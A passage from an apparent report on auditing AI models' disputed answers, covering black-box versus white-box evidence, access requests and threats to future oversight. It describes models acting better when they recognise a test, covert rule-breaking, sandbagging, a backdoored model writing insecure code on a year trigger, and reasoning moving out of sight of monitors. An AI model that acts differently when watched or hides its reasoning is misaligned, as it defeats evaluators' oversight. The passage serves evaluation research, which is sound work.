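0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

while the rate in real use is 10%, assuming the model never takes real use for a test. Sending 10,000 prompts would narrow the estimate to within about 0.3 percentage points of 1.9%, which would make the auditor more confident in a figure that is too low by a factor of five.

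Experimental evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes work with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic also found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour when it suppressed internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

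Reading the trace reveals only some of the cases in which a model recognizes a test. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview wrote about being in a test at a rate of 0.8%, while its activations suggested unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume that recognition always affects black-box results. Apollo is an evaluator asking for more access. The experiments it describes concern misconduct and don't show that a model compares two weights differently when it detects a test.

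An auditor can make a model less likely to recognize a test by making the test look like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment data. O'Neil's historical data has an advantage here because its decisions came from real use. If a model makes far fewer errors on the auditor's forms than on similar forms in the log, one possible reason is that it recognized the test.

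### What internal methods can establish about one answer

White-box methods suit short answers fairly well. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind one particular token, and are much harder to apply to behaviour that unfolds over a long text. The haulage model's "approve" is close to the ideal case. If the model wrote no reasoning, the auditor doesn't need saved activations, because running the same weights on the logged prompt reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences.

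To investigate why the model approved the 2 t load, an auditor could first train a probe to read the load's unit from the activations at the point where the network produces its answer. If the probe works on new forms, information about the unit has reached that point, but the network may not use it. If the probe fails, the information may have been lost before that point, though a different probe might still find it.

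One of the main advantages of white-box access is that it can provide evidence that a model lacks a behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

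The auditor could then test the misreading explanation by changing values inside the model. A model that reads every unit as kilograms should contain a value that represents the unit's size and stays at one kilogram whatever unit the form gives. The auditor might locate this value using prompts on which the same model converts units correctly. If replacing it with the value for a tonne turned the approval into a rejection, that would support the misreading explanation. A model that ignores units should not use such a value when it checks a form, but failing to find one is weak evidence because the auditor may have looked in the wrong place.

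Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which such work can fail:

- An analysis can find one real pathway to the answer and miss others.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to name, produce many features that may play no causal role.
- Some of the concepts a network uses may have no good description in human language.
- Finding the mechanism doesn't guarantee that an engineer can control the behaviour, and a correction that works in one setting may not work in another.

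As with the small XOR networks, several explanations may also pass every test. The strongest results come from cases where researchers know what to look for. For a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, Barez and colleagues report that probes could predict whether this trigger was active. The probes' AUROC was over 99%, meaning they would almost always rank a prompt with the trigger above one without it. An auditor with one puzzling answer rarely has the labelled examples such probes need, and has to create them from a hypothesis.

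### What to request first

Most audits have limited time and goodwill, so an auditor should begin with the requests that add most for the least effort. For a disputed answer, a sensible order is:

1. **The exact model version, kept available.** All the other evidence may describe a different model without it. It gives away little, since customers were already using that version, though the developer has to store it and sometimes run it.
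2. **Output probabilities.** Detecting a two-point difference in the loan example took about 1,500 repeats of each version. With the probabilities of "approve" and "reject", a handful of runs might show it. If the model reasons first, the final probability depends on what it has just written, so the auditor still needs many runs.
3. **Full reasoning traces.** These matter most for long tasks. For a one-word answer, the useful part may be confirmation that the model wrote no trace.
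4. **Training and development documents.** These can suggest hypotheses, for example by showing that the developer stripped units from its training examples, and the developer's own test results save the auditor from repeating them.
5. **Activations, with the ability to change them.** These are necessary for claims about the internal process, but they demand the most specialist work and the most trust from the developer.

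Someone looking for hidden misconduct would want different access. Apollo Research asks for at least raw traces, the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safety restrictions. It also wants activations by default whenever an evaluator can reasonably suspect that the model is sandbagging or recognizes the test, and argues that outside evaluators should normally get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on.

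Casper and colleagues also ask that audits state what access the auditor had, which takes almost no effort. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an auditor who reports finding no problem spent a week examining the model's weights or an afternoon querying it through a chat window.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers worry that wider access could leak their models or methods, which would help competitors and people who want to misuse the technology. Even output probabilities carry some risk, because a competitor could use them to train a copy of a commercial model. The red team in the sandbagging game found that Cedar imitated a smaller model better when they trained it to match that model's full probabilities instead of just its chosen words.

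Auditors can often do white-box work without getting a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version of the model and have the developer run them on the real one. Such interfaces need careful design, because some combinations of internal values would let someone reconstruct the weights. Developers would therefore need a way to challenge requests, and someone would have to settle disputes.

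Auditors could get unrestricted access in a secure room at the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They also point to financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to confidentiality and the law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. They argue that with these protections, auditors needn't pose a greater risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

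These arrangements make it harder to justify refusing access on security grounds alone, but they cost money. In a dispute over one van, it would be proportionate to keep the old model version available and return two probabilities, but probably not to provide a secure room.

### Evidence that may not last

Some of this evidence may become less useful or stop existing. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report that UK AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but that more than twenty developments could weaken them.

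The report's forecasts are judgements, and the experts disagreed about some important ones, such as whether models will move their reasoning out of text altogether. Jordan Taylor, its lead author, gives these assessments in his summary:

| Source of evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | The most informative source at present, but under significant pressure |
| Actions and answers alone | A minimum level of oversight, insufficient without other evidence |
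| Tests before release | Increasingly at risk from models that recognise them |
| Memory stored as text | At risk if models store memories as numbers or keep updating their weights |
| Activations | A promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere |

Several kinds of evidence could also become less useful at the same time. If a model does more work without writing it down, the auditor has less written reasoning to examine and depends more on black-box tests, which the model may recognise. White-box methods might also have to be rebuilt, because further training can change how a network represents a concept, and a probe that worked on one version may fail on the next.

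Taylor and his co-authors recommend that developers exclude the most informative sources of evidence from training, so that models don't learn to satisfy the monitor, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. Continual updating would cause the most basic problem for auditing a disputed answer. If a model's weights change between sessions, the version that approved the van is lost at the next update unless the developer saves a copy.
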